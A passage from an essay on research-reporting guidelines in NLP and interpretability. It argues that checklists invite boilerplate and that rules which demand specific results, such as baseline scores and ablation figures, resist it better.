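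### The risk of boilerplate

Researchers can satisfy almost any of these rules with boilerplate. Lin and Liu recognise this objection to their protocol, and reply that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Their own audit suggests this would be difficult. Two coders with the same instructions agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how far each abstract disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu also provide templates to copy into methods sections, which could help newcomers but could equally produce many identical paragraphs.

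Lan and colleagues worry that passing a checklist can give a study a "false sense of rigor". They want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and only one part of a reviewer's judgment. They also disagree with researchers who think practical success makes such guidelines unnecessary, because people still have to agree on what it means to say a model "steers well" and check whether the benchmark reflects real use.

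A compulsory section can still be uninformative. ACL Rolling Review rejects any paper without a limitations section before reviewers see it, but that section could contain only a generic statement such as "Our circuit may be incomplete," which would fit any paper about circuits. Readers can judge how incomplete the circuit was if the section gives a result specific to the paper, such as "When we ablated all the name movers, the score fell by only 5%."

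Rules that require a specific result are harder to satisfy with boilerplate than rules that require a discussion. An author can write a paragraph about the importance of baselines without running any, but can't fill in a baseline's score without running it or lying. A blank also shows readers that nobody has made the comparison. At COLING, one researcher pointed out that authors might use the published review forms to shape their papers, and the chairs considered this an advantage. If the form requires the best simple alternative and its score, authors who write for the form will have to find out that score.
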